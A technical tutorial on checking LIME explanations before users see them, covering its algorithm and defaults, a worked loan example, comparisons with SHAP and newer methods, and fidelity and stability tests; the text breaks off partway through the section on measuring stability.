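# Checking LIME and Similar Explanation Methods Before Users See Them: Fidelity, Stability, Scope and Misreading

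## How LIME explains a single prediction

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, or LIME, explains a single output of a machine-learning model, such as a refused loan or a flagged patient. It alters the case in many ways, records how the model's output changes, and fits a much simpler model to the results. The simple model's weights are the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers citing it as of January 2025. Because the explanation comes from a fitted model, it can misdescribe the original model even when the code runs without error, so a developer has reason to check it before showing it to a loan officer or a patient.

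A machine-learning model uses a rule learned from past cases to turn inputs, called features, into an output. In a loan application, the features might be income, debt and age. People can read some models directly, such as a short decision tree or a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Nobody can read a deep neural network or a forest of a thousand trees this way, even with the code and every parameter, so such models are called black boxes. LIME is "model-agnostic", meaning that it works with any model, because it uses only inputs and outputs. Here, "black-box model" means whichever model someone is explaining.

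LIME's explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has been trained. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warn that such explanations may not reflect the true rationale for a prediction. LIME's explanations are also local because they concern the output for one case, whereas a global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour. A local explanation shown beside a single recommendation, such as a treatment, a film or a loan refusal, is a recommendation-specific explanation and applies only to that recommendation.

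Different people use such an explanation in different ways. The developer builds or installs the model and the explanation method, and can normally rerun both. A domain expert, such as a clinician or a fraud analyst, knows the subject of the decision but not necessarily the model. The end user acts on the recommendation, and the person affected lives with the result. One person may fill two of these roles. In the opening example of Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor is both end user and domain expert, and the hope is that he or she can use medical knowledge to decide whether to accept the prediction.

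### From the case to a list of weights

LIME first rewrites the case as a row of on/off features that a person can understand, whatever input the black-box model takes. For a text, each feature records whether a word is present. For an image, each feature records whether a patch of similar pixels (a "superpixel") is visible or greyed out. A numerical column in a table, such as income, can't be switched off, so the public code divides it into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. The on/off feature then records whether a value falls into the same bin as the applicant's, and the explanation is about a statement such as "income between 30,000 and 45,000", not income in general. For text, images and tables alike, the original case becomes a row of ones.

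LIME next generates the neighbourhood, a set of altered copies of the case. For text, the code picks at random how many of the distinct words to remove, from one to all of them, then picks which ones and deletes every occurrence of each (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). The average copy therefore loses slightly more than half of its distinct words, which puts it much further from the original than "neighbourhood" suggests. For tables, the code draws a bin for each column and then a value inside that bin. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) points out that it samples each column separately, so the copies do not preserve correlations in the training data. A copy may describe a twenty-year-old with thirty years of employment, and the model will still score it.

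The code then passes every copy to the black-box model and records the output. The output must be a number, so for a model that sorts cases into classes, LIME uses the probability of one class and explains each class separately. This step takes the most computing time, because an explanation with 5,000 copies requires 5,000 calls to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that an explanation took under three seconds for a forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop, but about ten minutes per image for Inception, a large image-recognition network of the time.

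Copies close to the original should count for more than distant ones, so each receives a weight that shrinks with distance. LIME then fits a surrogate, usually a linear model with few terms, to the weighted outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation $\xi(x)$ of a case $x$ as

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \,\bigl[\, \Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) \,\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the black-box model, $G$ is the family of simple models that the developer allows, and $g$ is one candidate from that family. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces $f$ around $x$, with $\pi_x$ defining what counts as "around". The term $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, for instance the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. The formula selects the candidate with the smallest sum of the two, a surrogate that is accurate near the case and still short enough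 to read. For the loss, Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z' \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

The set $\mathcal{Z}$ holds the altered copies. Each copy appears in two forms, $z$ as the black-box model receives it and $z'$ as a row of ones and zeros for the surrogate. The weight of a copy comes from an exponential kernel,

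$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

in which $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. The original case, at distance zero, has weight 1. A copy at distance $\sigma$ has weight 0.37, and one at twice that distance has about 0.02.

To keep the surrogate short, Ribeiro and colleagues set $\Omega$ to infinity for any linear model with more than $K$ non-zero weights. An exact search under that rule is intractable, so they first choose $K$ features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero. They then fit the weights of those features by weighted least squares. The user sees the weights in order of size, each with its sign, as a bar chart or as highlighted words or image patches. Each weight is an attribution, the number the explanation assigns to a feature as its contribution to the output.

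### The default settings

Few developers set all of this by hand, so the public code's defaults matter. The LIME package documentation lists the following defaults.

| Data | Altered copies | Kernel width | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 5,000 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | Euclidean |
| Text | 5,000 | 25 | cosine |
| Images | 1,000 | 0.25 | cosine |

The widths for text and images are closer than they look, because Mardaoui and Garreau found that the text code multiplies the cosine distance by 100, so a width of 25 there corresponds to 0.25 in the formula. For tables, a copy of the source file *lime tabular* and *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) both confirm the documented width. Garreau and von Luxburg print it as √(0.75*d*) for *d* columns, but in the code the 0.75 is outside the root.

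The source file also takes the square root of the exponential in the 2016 formula. This makes the kernel $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$, so a width of 1 in the paper corresponds to about 0.71 in the code. With the default width and the default bins, a copy that differs from the case in every column still has a weight of $\exp(-8/9)$, or about 0.41, however many columns the table has.

The code also differs from the paper in using ridge regression by default, which adds a small penalty on the squared weights. Garreau and von Luxburg show that with 5,000 copies and a reasonable width, the result is practically the same as plain least squares, but the penalty starts to affect the result when the width is small. By default, explanations for tables and text use at most ten features. If the developer asks for six or fewer, the code adds them one at a time. Otherwise, it fits a model on all the features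 and keeps those with the largest weights.

### A loan example

Suppose a model scores loan applications, and an applicant meets two conditions, "steady income" and "low debt". The model outputs 0.9 when both conditions hold, 0.3 when only one does and 0.2 when neither does. Two on/off features allow only four possible copies, so random sampling is unnecessary. With the kernel from the 2016 paper, Euclidean distance and a width of 1, the squared distance is the number of conditions removed, so each copy's weight is exp(−number removed).

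| Steady income | Low debt | Model output | Removed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3679 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3679 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1353 |

The surrogate has an intercept $a$ and one weight per condition. The two conditions play identical parts in the table, so their weights must be equal; call both $b$. Without a complexity penalty, the fit minimises

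$$(0.9 - a - 2b)^2 + 2(0.3679)(0.3 - a - b)^2 + 0.1353\,(0.2 - a)^2$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ to zero gives two equations:

$$1.8711\,a + 2.7358\,b = 1.1478$$
$$2.7358\,a + 4.7358\,b = 2.0207$$

The first equation gives $a = 0.6134 - 1.4621\,b$. Substituting this into the second gives $0.7358\,b = 0.3425$, so $b$ is about 0.47 and $a$ is about −0.07. The loan officer would see "steady income +0.47, low debt +0.47".

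The attribution of 0.47 for steady income is a weighted average of two drops in the score. Removing steady income lowers the score by 0.6 if low debt is present (from 0.9 to 0.3) and by 0.1 if it is absent (from 0.3 to 0.2). With weights of 1 and 0.3679, the average is (0.6 + 0.0368) / 1.3679 = 0.47. The weights depend on the kernel, and a wider kernel would pull the average down towards 0.35. The intercept, −0.07, is the surrogate's output for an applicant who meets neither condition. A probability cannot be negative, but that applicant has little weight in the fit, so the error there has little effect on it.

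### How SHAP differs

Many studies compare LIME with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed a year later in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP also gives each feature in a case one number, but it calculates the numbers using a method from game theory. It starts from a base value, the model's average output when no feature is known, and adds the features one at a time. A feature's attribution, called its Shapley value, is the change in output when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders. In the loan example, steady income adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.35, and low debt gets the same. With a base of 0.2, the total is 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.9, which equals the model's output. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. LIME's surrogate does not have it, and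 its numbers for the same loan sum to 0.86.

Lundberg and Lee proved that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values combine local accuracy with two further properties. The first is that a feature absent from the case gets zero. The second is that a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) states the same uniqueness result. Lundberg and Lee also recover the Shapley values from LIME's weighted least squares by dropping the penalty and replacing the kernel, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) derives several other attribution methods from the same fit with different kernels. The replacement kernel has no width to set. It forces the fit through the original case and through the case with everything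 removed. It gives a copy with one feature removed the same weight as a copy with only one feature left, so it does not weight copies by their closeness to the case, as LIME's kernel does. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the change of kernel significantly alters how non-linear effects are divided among features, and the gap between 0.47 and 0.35 is a small example. Like LIME, SHAP has trouble with unrealistic copies, because its usual approximations also assume that features are independent.

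### What the developer chooses

The developer chooses the features, the sampling, the kernel width and the length of a LIME explanation, or accepts the defaults, because the black-box model doesn't determine them. Most failures found later in testing result from one of these choices.

The features limit what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". A list of visible and hidden patches cannot convey that the model based this label on the tone of the whole picture. The sampling determines which inputs the method runs through the model, including impossible applicants. Because the sampling is random, a second run fits the surrogate to different copies unless the developer fixes the random seed.

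Kernel width is the hardest of the four to justify. The width should be small where the model's output curves sharply and can be larger where the output is nearly straight, but a developer who knew that shape around each case would have little need for LIME. Stadler and colleagues suppose that the default width for tabular data is the value that worked best in the original developers' experiments. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width for text, where changing it can even reverse the sign of an attribution.

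The number of features in an explanation affects what the reader learns. If the developer of the loan system asked for one feature instead of two, LIME would have to drop one of two equally important conditions. The remaining condition would keep its weight of 0.47, and the loan officer would see "steady income" with no sign that low debt mattered just as much.

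## Fidelity: whether the explanation matches the model

Authors use "fidelity" for two different claims about an explanation. Surrogate fidelity means that the surrogate's outputs are close to the black-box model's in the neighbourhood. Attribution correctness means that the features marked as important in the explanation are the ones the black-box model relies on for this case. Surrogate fidelity is easy to measure, because LIME has already collected the model's outputs and can compute the surrogate's. Attribution correctness is much harder to measure, because the developer would already have to know what the model relies on.

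Fidelity is separate from accuracy, which measures how often the black-box model's outputs are correct. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It labelled 94% of the held-out posts correctly, yet LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the reasons for one of its predictions. These words have no connection with either subject, so a reader might wrongly conclude that LIME had failed. The fault was in the model, which had learned to use "Posting" because the word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a separate collection of web pages about religion, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. How sensible an explanation looks therefore doesn't show whether it matches the model.

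### Scoring the surrogate in the loan example

Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a model's output may curve so sharply around a case that no linear explanation is faithful to it. They suggest estimating the faithfulness of each explanation on the altered copies and showing the estimate to the user. A common way to do this is the weighted $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,\bigl(f(z_i) - g(z_i')\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\bigl(f(z_i) - \bar f\,\bigr)^2}$$

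Here $\pi_i$ is the weight of copy $i$, and $\bar f$ is the weighted average of the model's outputs. An $R^2$ of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces the model's output on every copy. An $R^2$ of 0 means that it does no better than answering with the average each time. The root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the typical size of a miss, in the units of the model's output:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,\bigl(f(z_i) - g(z_i')\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i}}$$

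In the loan example, LIME gave each of the two conditions a weight of 0.47 and set the intercept at −0.07. The surrogate's outputs compare with the model's as follows.

| Steady income | Low debt | Weight | Model | Surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3679 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3679 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1353 | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.27 |

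The weighted squared errors add up to 0.0181. The weighted average of the model's outputs is 0.613, and the weighted squared deviations from it add up to 0.1775. The $R^2$ is therefore 1 − 0.0181/0.1775, or about 0.90, and the RMSE is √(0.0181/1.8711), or about 0.10.

An explanation with an $R^2$ of 0.90, which many developers would release, can still mislead a loan officer. An officer who reads "steady income +0.47" will expect the applicant's score to drop by 0.47, from 0.90 to 0.43, if the applicant loses that income, but the model's score drops by 0.60, to 0.30. If the lender approves applications that score 0.40 or more, the officer will expect an approval when the model's score leads to a refusal.

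The average fit looks good because a linear surrogate can absorb much of an interaction without representing it. With $s$ for steady income and $d$ for low debt, this formula reproduces the loan model exactly:

$$f = 0.2 + 0.1\,s + 0.1\,d + 0.5\,s d$$

The last term is the largest, and it counts only when both conditions hold. The surrogate has no such term, so the fit spreads the 0.5 over the two separate weights. This comes close to the model's output on the most heavily weighted copies, and the $R^2$ falls only to 0.90. The unexplained tenth of the variance is the part of the interaction that the two weights can't capture. A reader needs that part to know what happens when one condition changes.

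The score also depends on the weights. If all four copies have equal weight, the same surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.70 and an RMSE of 0.15, because the badly fitted copy with neither condition now counts as much as the others. An $R^2$ for a LIME explanation means little unless the developer also states the kernel width and how the copies were sampled.

### Scoring on the copies used for the fit

Ribeiro and colleagues propose estimating faithfulness on the same copies that LIME used to fit the surrogate. This overstates the surrogate's faithfulness, because least squares chooses the weights that minimize the error on those copies. Suppose the loan applicant's sample contained only the original case and the two copies with one condition removed. A surrogate with an intercept of −0.3 and weights of 0.6 fits all three exactly, so its $R^2$ is 1. But for the copy with both conditions removed,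 which the sample missed, the surrogate gives −0.3 and the model gives 0.2.

The remedy is to score the surrogate on fresh copies. With thousands of copies and a short explanation, the error on fresh copies can differ very little from the error on the copies used for fitting. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) compared LIME with two methods of their own on 16 public datasets, using 5,000 copies and five non-zero coefficients per explanation. For every dataset and method, the average squared errors on fresh and fitting copies were within 0.005 of each other. The difference is more of a concern when a developer uses fewer copies to save computing time or allows a long explanation.

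However, testing the surrogate on new samples from the same sampler will not reveal flaws in that sampler. If LIME fits its surrogate on impossible applicants, a test on more of them can show only that the surrogate matches the model on impossible applicants.

Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) report fidelity scores for LIME in *ABLE*. They trained three kinds of neural network on each of six public datasets, explained 100 cases per dataset, repeated this with ten random seeds and computed $R^2$ on copies kept out of the fit. LIME averaged 0.50 over the 18 networks and scored below 0.5 on nine of them. Its lowest score was 0.026, for a network that predicts forest type, and its highest was 0.946, for one that predicts income from census data.

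Their three networks for predicting credit default were each right on about 82% of test cases, but LIME's $R^2$ was 0.41 on one, 0.83 on another and 0.39 on the third. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well LIME fits it, and a developer who replaces one model with an equally accurate one has to measure fidelity again.

ABLE fits its surrogate to pairs of points that lie just on either side of the model's decision boundary, the line where the predicted class changes. Its best version averaged 0.91. However, Khadka and colleagues scored each method on its own neighbourhood, so the 0.91 and 0.50 come from different points, and the gap between the methods is less certain than it looks.

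A surrogate can have a low $R^2$ even when its errors are small. If the model's output hardly changes across the neighbourhood, there is almost no variation to explain, so $R^2$ can be near 0 while the surrogate's predictions are off by only a thousandth. But the RMSE is tiny in such a neighbourhood even if the attributions are noise. Each measure can reveal a problem that the other does not, so it makes sense to report both, together with the range of the model's outputs.

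### Testing on models whose features are known

The most direct test of whether an attribution is correct uses a model that people can read. The developer treats the model as a black box, runs LIME on it and compares the features LIME lists with the ones the model uses.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's fidelity on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. They trained two readable classifiers, a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree, so that neither used more than ten words for any review. They then asked LIME for ten words per review and measured recall, the share of the words the classifier used that appeared in the explanation. Average recall was over 90% for both classifiers on both sets of reviews. An older method, which approximates the whole model and uses the slope of that approximation at the case being explained, had low recall throughout.

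This result is good evidence that LIME can find the right words under very favourable conditions. Recall does not penalise extra words, so if the classifier used four words for a review, a ten-word explanation that included all four would score 100% even if the other six played no part. The test did not check the size or sign of the attributions either. The two classifiers took the presence of words as input, which is also how LIME describes a text, so no information was lost in converting between the model's features and LIME's. Ribeiro and colleagues also used 15,000 copies per explanation, three times the default.

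Even for a linear model, knowing the model does not always determine the right attribution. Suppose that a loan score rises by 0.01 for every 1,000 of income, and that incomes in the four quartile bins average 15,000, 35,000, 50,000 and 80,000. Income then contributes an average of 0.15, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.80 to the score in those bins. For an applicant in the second bin, LIME compares 0.35 with the average of the other three bins, 0.48, and gives income an attribution of about −0.13. The model's coefficient for income is positive, so a tester who took it as the correct answer would record a sign error.

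The value −0.13 is still a reasonable measure of whether this applicant's income bin helps or hurts compared with the other bins. An applicant in the third bin would get about +0.07 from the same model. The tester needs to decide in advance which question the explanation should answer, and the interface needs to display that question. Otherwise a loan officer could take a negative number beside "income" to mean that higher incomes lower the score.

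### Removing the features at the top of the list

When nobody can read a model directly, developers usually check the explanation with a removal test. The developer replaces the top-ranked features in the explanation with neutral values, such as averages, and runs the model again. If the model relies on those features, its output should change more than when the developer replaces other features.

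A removal test can fail a correct explanation when either of two features is enough to produce the same score. If a model scored 0.9 whenever an applicant had a steady income or low debt, then removing either one would leave the score unchanged for an applicant who had both, and testing one feature at a time would make both seem irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues observed this in 2016 with a comparison method that removes features one at a time, which did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regression because changing one feature often has no effect on a tree's output.

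Replacing an applicant's income and age with averages, while leaving everything else as it was, may also produce an applicant unlike any in the model's training data. The model's output for that applicant may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones.

An audit from August 2026 shows that the scoring formula needs checking as well. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, tested SHAP and LIME on models that predict the level of malnutrition in regions of Madagascar. The data had 253 records and 83 features, and the audit covered 30 test cases. For each case, they replaced the top $k$ features with their averages and computed

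$$F_k(x) = 1 - \frac{\lvert f(x) - f(x_{\setminus F_k})\rvert}{\lvert f(x)\rvert + \epsilon}$$

where $x_{\setminus F_k}$ is the case after the replacement and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They read a score near 1 as a sign that removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction, and a score near 0 as a sign that the model does not rely on them.

The formula implies the reverse, because an explanation that finds the influential features gets a lower score than one that misses them. Removing a feature that the model ignores leaves the output unchanged, so the fraction is 0 and the score is 1. In the loan example, removing steady income moves the output from 0.9 to 0.3, so the score is 1 − 0.6/0.9, or 0.33.

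Subtracting each score from 1 gives the average change in the output as a share of the original output. The next table shows this change for two of the models, a neural network and an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees.

| Model | Method | 3 features removed | 10 removed | 41 removed | 82 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | SHAP | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| XGBoost | LIME | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
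| Neural network | SHAP | 16% | 27% | 30% | 27% |
| Neural network | LIME | 2% | 4% | 23% | 27% |

The XGBoost scores stayed at about 0.62 whether Ralinirina and colleagues removed three features or 82. They conclude that the model is overconfident. They argue that when its output is always close to 0 or 1, removing any set of features shifts it by a roughly constant fraction, so the test can no longer separate good explanations from bad ones. This argument does not follow from the formula. If removal barely changed the output, the score would be close to 1, as they note elsewhere in the paper, but a score of 0.62 means the output changed by more than a third.

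A simpler interpretation of the flat line is that the XGBoost model depends on very few features and both methods ranked them at the top, which would be a success for the methods. Replacing 82 of the 83 features turns the case into something close to an average record, so 38% is roughly the full difference between the model's output for the case and its output for such a record. Replacing only the top three features changes the output by about as much.

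Comparing the methods with a random ranking would show which of the two readings is right. If three features picked at random also moved the output by 38%, the test would be useless for this model, but if they moved it by only 1%, SHAP and LIME would have passed. The audit compares the two methods only with each other, so it can't settle this.

For the neural network, the reversal changes which method comes out ahead. Ralinirina and colleagues call LIME's top three features genuinely important because LIME scored 0.984 after three removals. But replacing those features changed the output by only 2% on average, compared with 16% for SHAP's top three. The researchers also average fidelity and stability into a single "Trust Score", which for this network is 0.81 for LIME and 0.73 for SHAP. Most of that difference comes from fidelity, where LIME scored higher because its top features had so little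 effect.

### Keeping the named features and changing the rest

A removal test changes only the features that the explanation names. The opposite test changes everything except those features, and the model's output should stay roughly the same if the explanation names what matters. Koriche and colleagues based their September 2026 work on this idea and call the result the relevance error.

Their example is an applicant whose loan a model approved, with two stated reasons: an income of at least 65,000 and debt payments of at most 30% of income. The relevance error is the chance that the model would refuse a random applicant who also meets both conditions. If it is 0.02, the explanation holds for 98% of the applicants it describes. For a linear explanation with weights $w$, the definition is

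$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac14\bigl(f(z) - f(x)\bigr)^2 \;\Big|\; w\cdot z = w\cdot x\Bigr]$$

The average includes only copies $z$ to which the explanation gives the same total as it gives to the case $x$. Model outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the factor of ¼ makes the error for a yes/no classifier equal to the probability of a different decision. The same explanation's fidelity error, which measures surrogate fidelity, is the average of ¼(*w·z* − *f(z)*)² over the whole neighbourhood.

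The loan model from the earlier example shows how the two can differ. An explanation that names only "steady income" covers applicants both with and without low debt. With the weights used in that example, 27% of those applicants lack low debt, and the model gives them 0.3, compared with 0.9 for the original applicant.

Koriche and colleagues trained a neural network on each of 16 datasets and explained ten cases per dataset. They compared LIME with two methods that enforce local accuracy, which they call anchoring. This requires an explanation to match the model's output for the case being explained, a property that SHAP has and LIME lacks. None of LIME's 160 explanations matched the model's output for the case. In seven of the 80 classification cases, the difference was larger than half the distance between the two classes.

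On fresh copies, LIME had a lower fidelity error on 14 of the 16 datasets than the anchored method that uses an optimisation solver. Its relevance error was higher on 15 datasets and tied on the other. Four of the classification datasets illustrate how large these differences were.

| Dataset | Fidelity error, LIME | Fidelity error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
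| Credit Approval | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| Adult (income) | 0.144 | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.094 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Nomao | 0.190 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.225 |

On the Nomao dataset, LIME fitted the neighbourhood better on average than the anchored method did. But about 40% of the copies that LIME's explanations described got a different decision from the original case, compared with about 23% for the anchored method.

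This happens because an explanation describes only some of the copies in the neighbourhood. In this experiment, each feature keeps its original value with a probability of 0.73, so all five named features keep theirs in 0.73⁵, or about 21%, of the copies. A surrogate can match the model closely on the other 79% and still match it poorly on these.

Anchoring limits how large the relevance error can be relative to the fidelity error. On a copy that matches all the named features, an anchored surrogate gives the model's output for the case, so any difference between the model's outputs for the copy and the case is also an error of the surrogate. The relevance error can then be at most 1/0.21, or about 4.8, times the fidelity error. Koriche and colleagues prove this bound for anchored explanations in general. Without anchoring, the bound can fail, and LIME's relevance error was 5.2 times its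 fidelity error on the dataset with the most features.

Even with 100,000 copies, LIME had a higher relevance error than the anchored methods had with 100 on the four datasets where the sample size was varied.

The inventors tested their own methods, using the measure those methods target. With ten cases per dataset, the spread within a dataset is often as large as the difference between methods, so the consistency across 15 datasets is more convincing than any single row. A developer can easily apply one part of the result by comparing the surrogate's output for the case with the model's. If the two are far apart, the explanation misstates the prediction it is supposed to explain, even if the surrogate fits well on average.

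### Why the match is poor

An explanation may not match the model partly because LIME's copies are unrealistic. LIME fits its explanation to the model's outputs on texts with half their words missing, or twenty-year-olds with thirty years of employment, and the model may treat real cases differently. Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, measured how far the copies are from real data. They repeated the text example of Ribeiro and colleagues with 717 test documents, using a statistical test to compare LIME's copies of each document with the nearest real documents in the training data. With 20 copies and 20 real documents, the test found a difference for all 717 test documents. The model's outputs on the copies and the real documents also differed for 72% of the test documents, and for all but one when 100 of each were compared. Both kinds of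 difference also appeared for all 188 photographs tested.

These tests show that the copies differ from real data, as expected when words are deleted, but the tests alone do not show that this makes the explanations worse. A statistical test detects smaller differences as the samples grow, so the rise from 72% to nearly 100% does not mean that larger samples are less realistic. Rahnama and Boström report only that larger shifts were associated with lower fidelity in some cases. They suggest sampling real training cases near the case being explained instead of deleting words at random. Later work has changed the sampling in many ways, and the December 2025 comparison described below suggests that sampling greatly affects the fit.

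Unrealistic copies also make it possible to hide what a model relies on, so an explanation can look harmless even when the model's decisions on real cases are harmful.

For tabular data, correlated features are a large part of the problem. LIME samples each column separately, so it can create applicants who earn little and spend a great deal. The training data may contain few or no such applicants, in which case the model's output for them depends on how it extrapolates.

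More realistic sampling, which preserves the correlation, makes related features harder to separate. If income and spending always moved together in the copies, a developer could not determine from the fit which of the two the model uses. The surrogate could give all the weight to either one with the same $R^2$, so surrogate fidelity would be high whether the attribution was right or wrong. In that situation, it may be safer to present the two as a group.

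Ribeiro and colleagues had curvature in mind when they warned that a faithful linear explanation may not exist. A straight line cannot follow a score that jumps at a threshold or bends within the neighbourhood, whatever copies are used. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) proposes HF-LIME, which addresses both the curvature and the sampling. It draws its copies directly from the area around the case, whereas LIME draws widely and then gives distant copies less weight. It also replaces the straight line with one that can bend at several points. The paper compares HF-LIME with LIME and with LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same closer sampling but keeps the straight line. The comparison covers five datasets, three kinds of model and six kernel widths, with 50,000 fresh copies for each score.

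LEMON's RMSE was 47% lower than LIME's on average, and HF-LIME's was 65% lower. Since LEMON changes only the sampling, sampling seems to account for most of the improvement, and fitting a curve instead of a straight line seems to remove about a third of the remaining error. In Shrestha and colleagues' table, LEMON had a lower error than HF-LIME in two settings, both for neural networks, although they write that HF-LIME had the lowest error in every setting.

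The size of the advantage over LIME is also doubtful because LIME's error was larger than a constant prediction's would have been. At its default kernel width, LIME had an RMSE of 0.65 for a neural network on the credit data and 0.99 for one on the breast cancer data. The networks output probabilities, so a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an RMSE of at most 0.5. LIME's linear surrogate must have predicted values far outside the range from 0 to 1.

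The likely explanation is how Shrestha and colleagues drew the test copies. They used the same procedure as HF-LIME and LEMON, which varies each feature around the case with a standard deviation about equal to the kernel width. For the 32 features of the breast cancer data, the default width is 4.2. If the features are standardised, the test copies spread about four times as widely as the training data. LIME draws its own copies using the spread of the training data, so the test would score LIME's line mostly on points outside the region where LIME fitted it.

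At small widths the errors are more believable, and HF-LIME still did better. With a random forest on the diabetes data and a width of 0.1, the RMSE was 0.072 for LIME, 0.036 for LEMON and 0.009 for HF-LIME. These scores all measure surrogate fidelity. Shrestha and colleagues did not test whether the features HF-LIME names are the ones the model uses. A bending line is also harder to summarize in a short list than a single weight per feature.

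Narrowing the kernel is the simplest response to curvature, but the kernel can become too narrow. Khadka and colleagues point out that when a case is far from the decision boundary, all the copies near it may fall on the same side. The surrogate then matches the model's decisions on every copy but still has the wrong slope, because none of the copies show where the decision changes.

The last cause is an explanation with too few features for the model. When LIME includes only one of the two loan conditions, that condition's attribution stays at 0.47, but the surrogate's $R^2$ falls from 0.90 to 0.45 and its RMSE rises from 0.10 to 0.23. Adding features usually improves the fit, but it does not always make LIME's explanation more dependable. When Koriche and colleagues raised the limit from one coefficient to eight, the relevance error of their anchored methods fell steadily on all four datasets.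 On the COMPAS data, LIME's error rose and fell, and with eight coefficients it was about four times that of the solver-based anchored method.

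## Stability: whether the explanation stays the same when it should

A LIME explanation can fit the model closely and still change from one run to the next, because each run fits the surrogate to a new random sample of altered copies of the input. A loan officer who reopens an application may then see different reasons from the day before, even though neither the application nor the model has changed. Stability is how little an explanation changes, and more of it isn't always better, because an explanation should change when the model starts treating the case differently.

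### When a change is a fault

The simplest check is to run the explanation method twice on the same case, with the same model and settings but a new random seed. Both explanations describe the same model behaviour, so any difference between them is sampling noise and counts as a fault. Re-run stability measures how closely the two explanations agree.

Input stability concerns two nearly identical cases, such as applicants whose incomes differ by 100. If the model treats both the same way, their explanations should be almost the same. If the model has a threshold between the two incomes and approves only one applicant, the explanations should differ.

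Sorting income into bins can make LIME's explanation change when it shouldn't, even without any randomness. In the linear loan model described under fidelity, the attribution for income was about −0.13 in the second bin and +0.07 in the third. Two applicants with incomes 100 apart, on either side of the boundary between these bins, get income attributions with opposite signs even though their scores differ by only 0.001.

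Changing the kernel width changes the neighbourhood LIME averages over, so a different result isn't necessarily wrong. The loan example's 0.47 and the lower value from a wider kernel are both fair averages for their neighbourhoods. The change becomes a problem when users don't know which width the developer chose, or when the developer tries several and keeps the most convenient result. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that changing one parameter can make an important feature disappear from the explanation, even for a linear model.

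After retraining, the explanation should change if the new model relies on different features, even if its accuracy and this applicant's score stay the same. When income and spending rise and fall together, one version of a model may use income and the next may use spending. The developer can check for this by running both versions on the same altered copies. Because LIME uses only inputs and outputs, any difference between the two explanations must then come from the models.

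The person reading the explanation can't run such checks. Knab and colleagues point out that someone who sees the reasons change doesn't know whether the model or the explanation method is responsible, and may lose confidence in either.

### Measuring the change

Suppose that two runs on one applicant give the following attributions, where tenure is the time spent in the current job.

| Run | Income | Debt | Age | Tenure |
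|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Cosine similarity treats each explanation as an arrow and measures how closely the two arrows point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2}}$$

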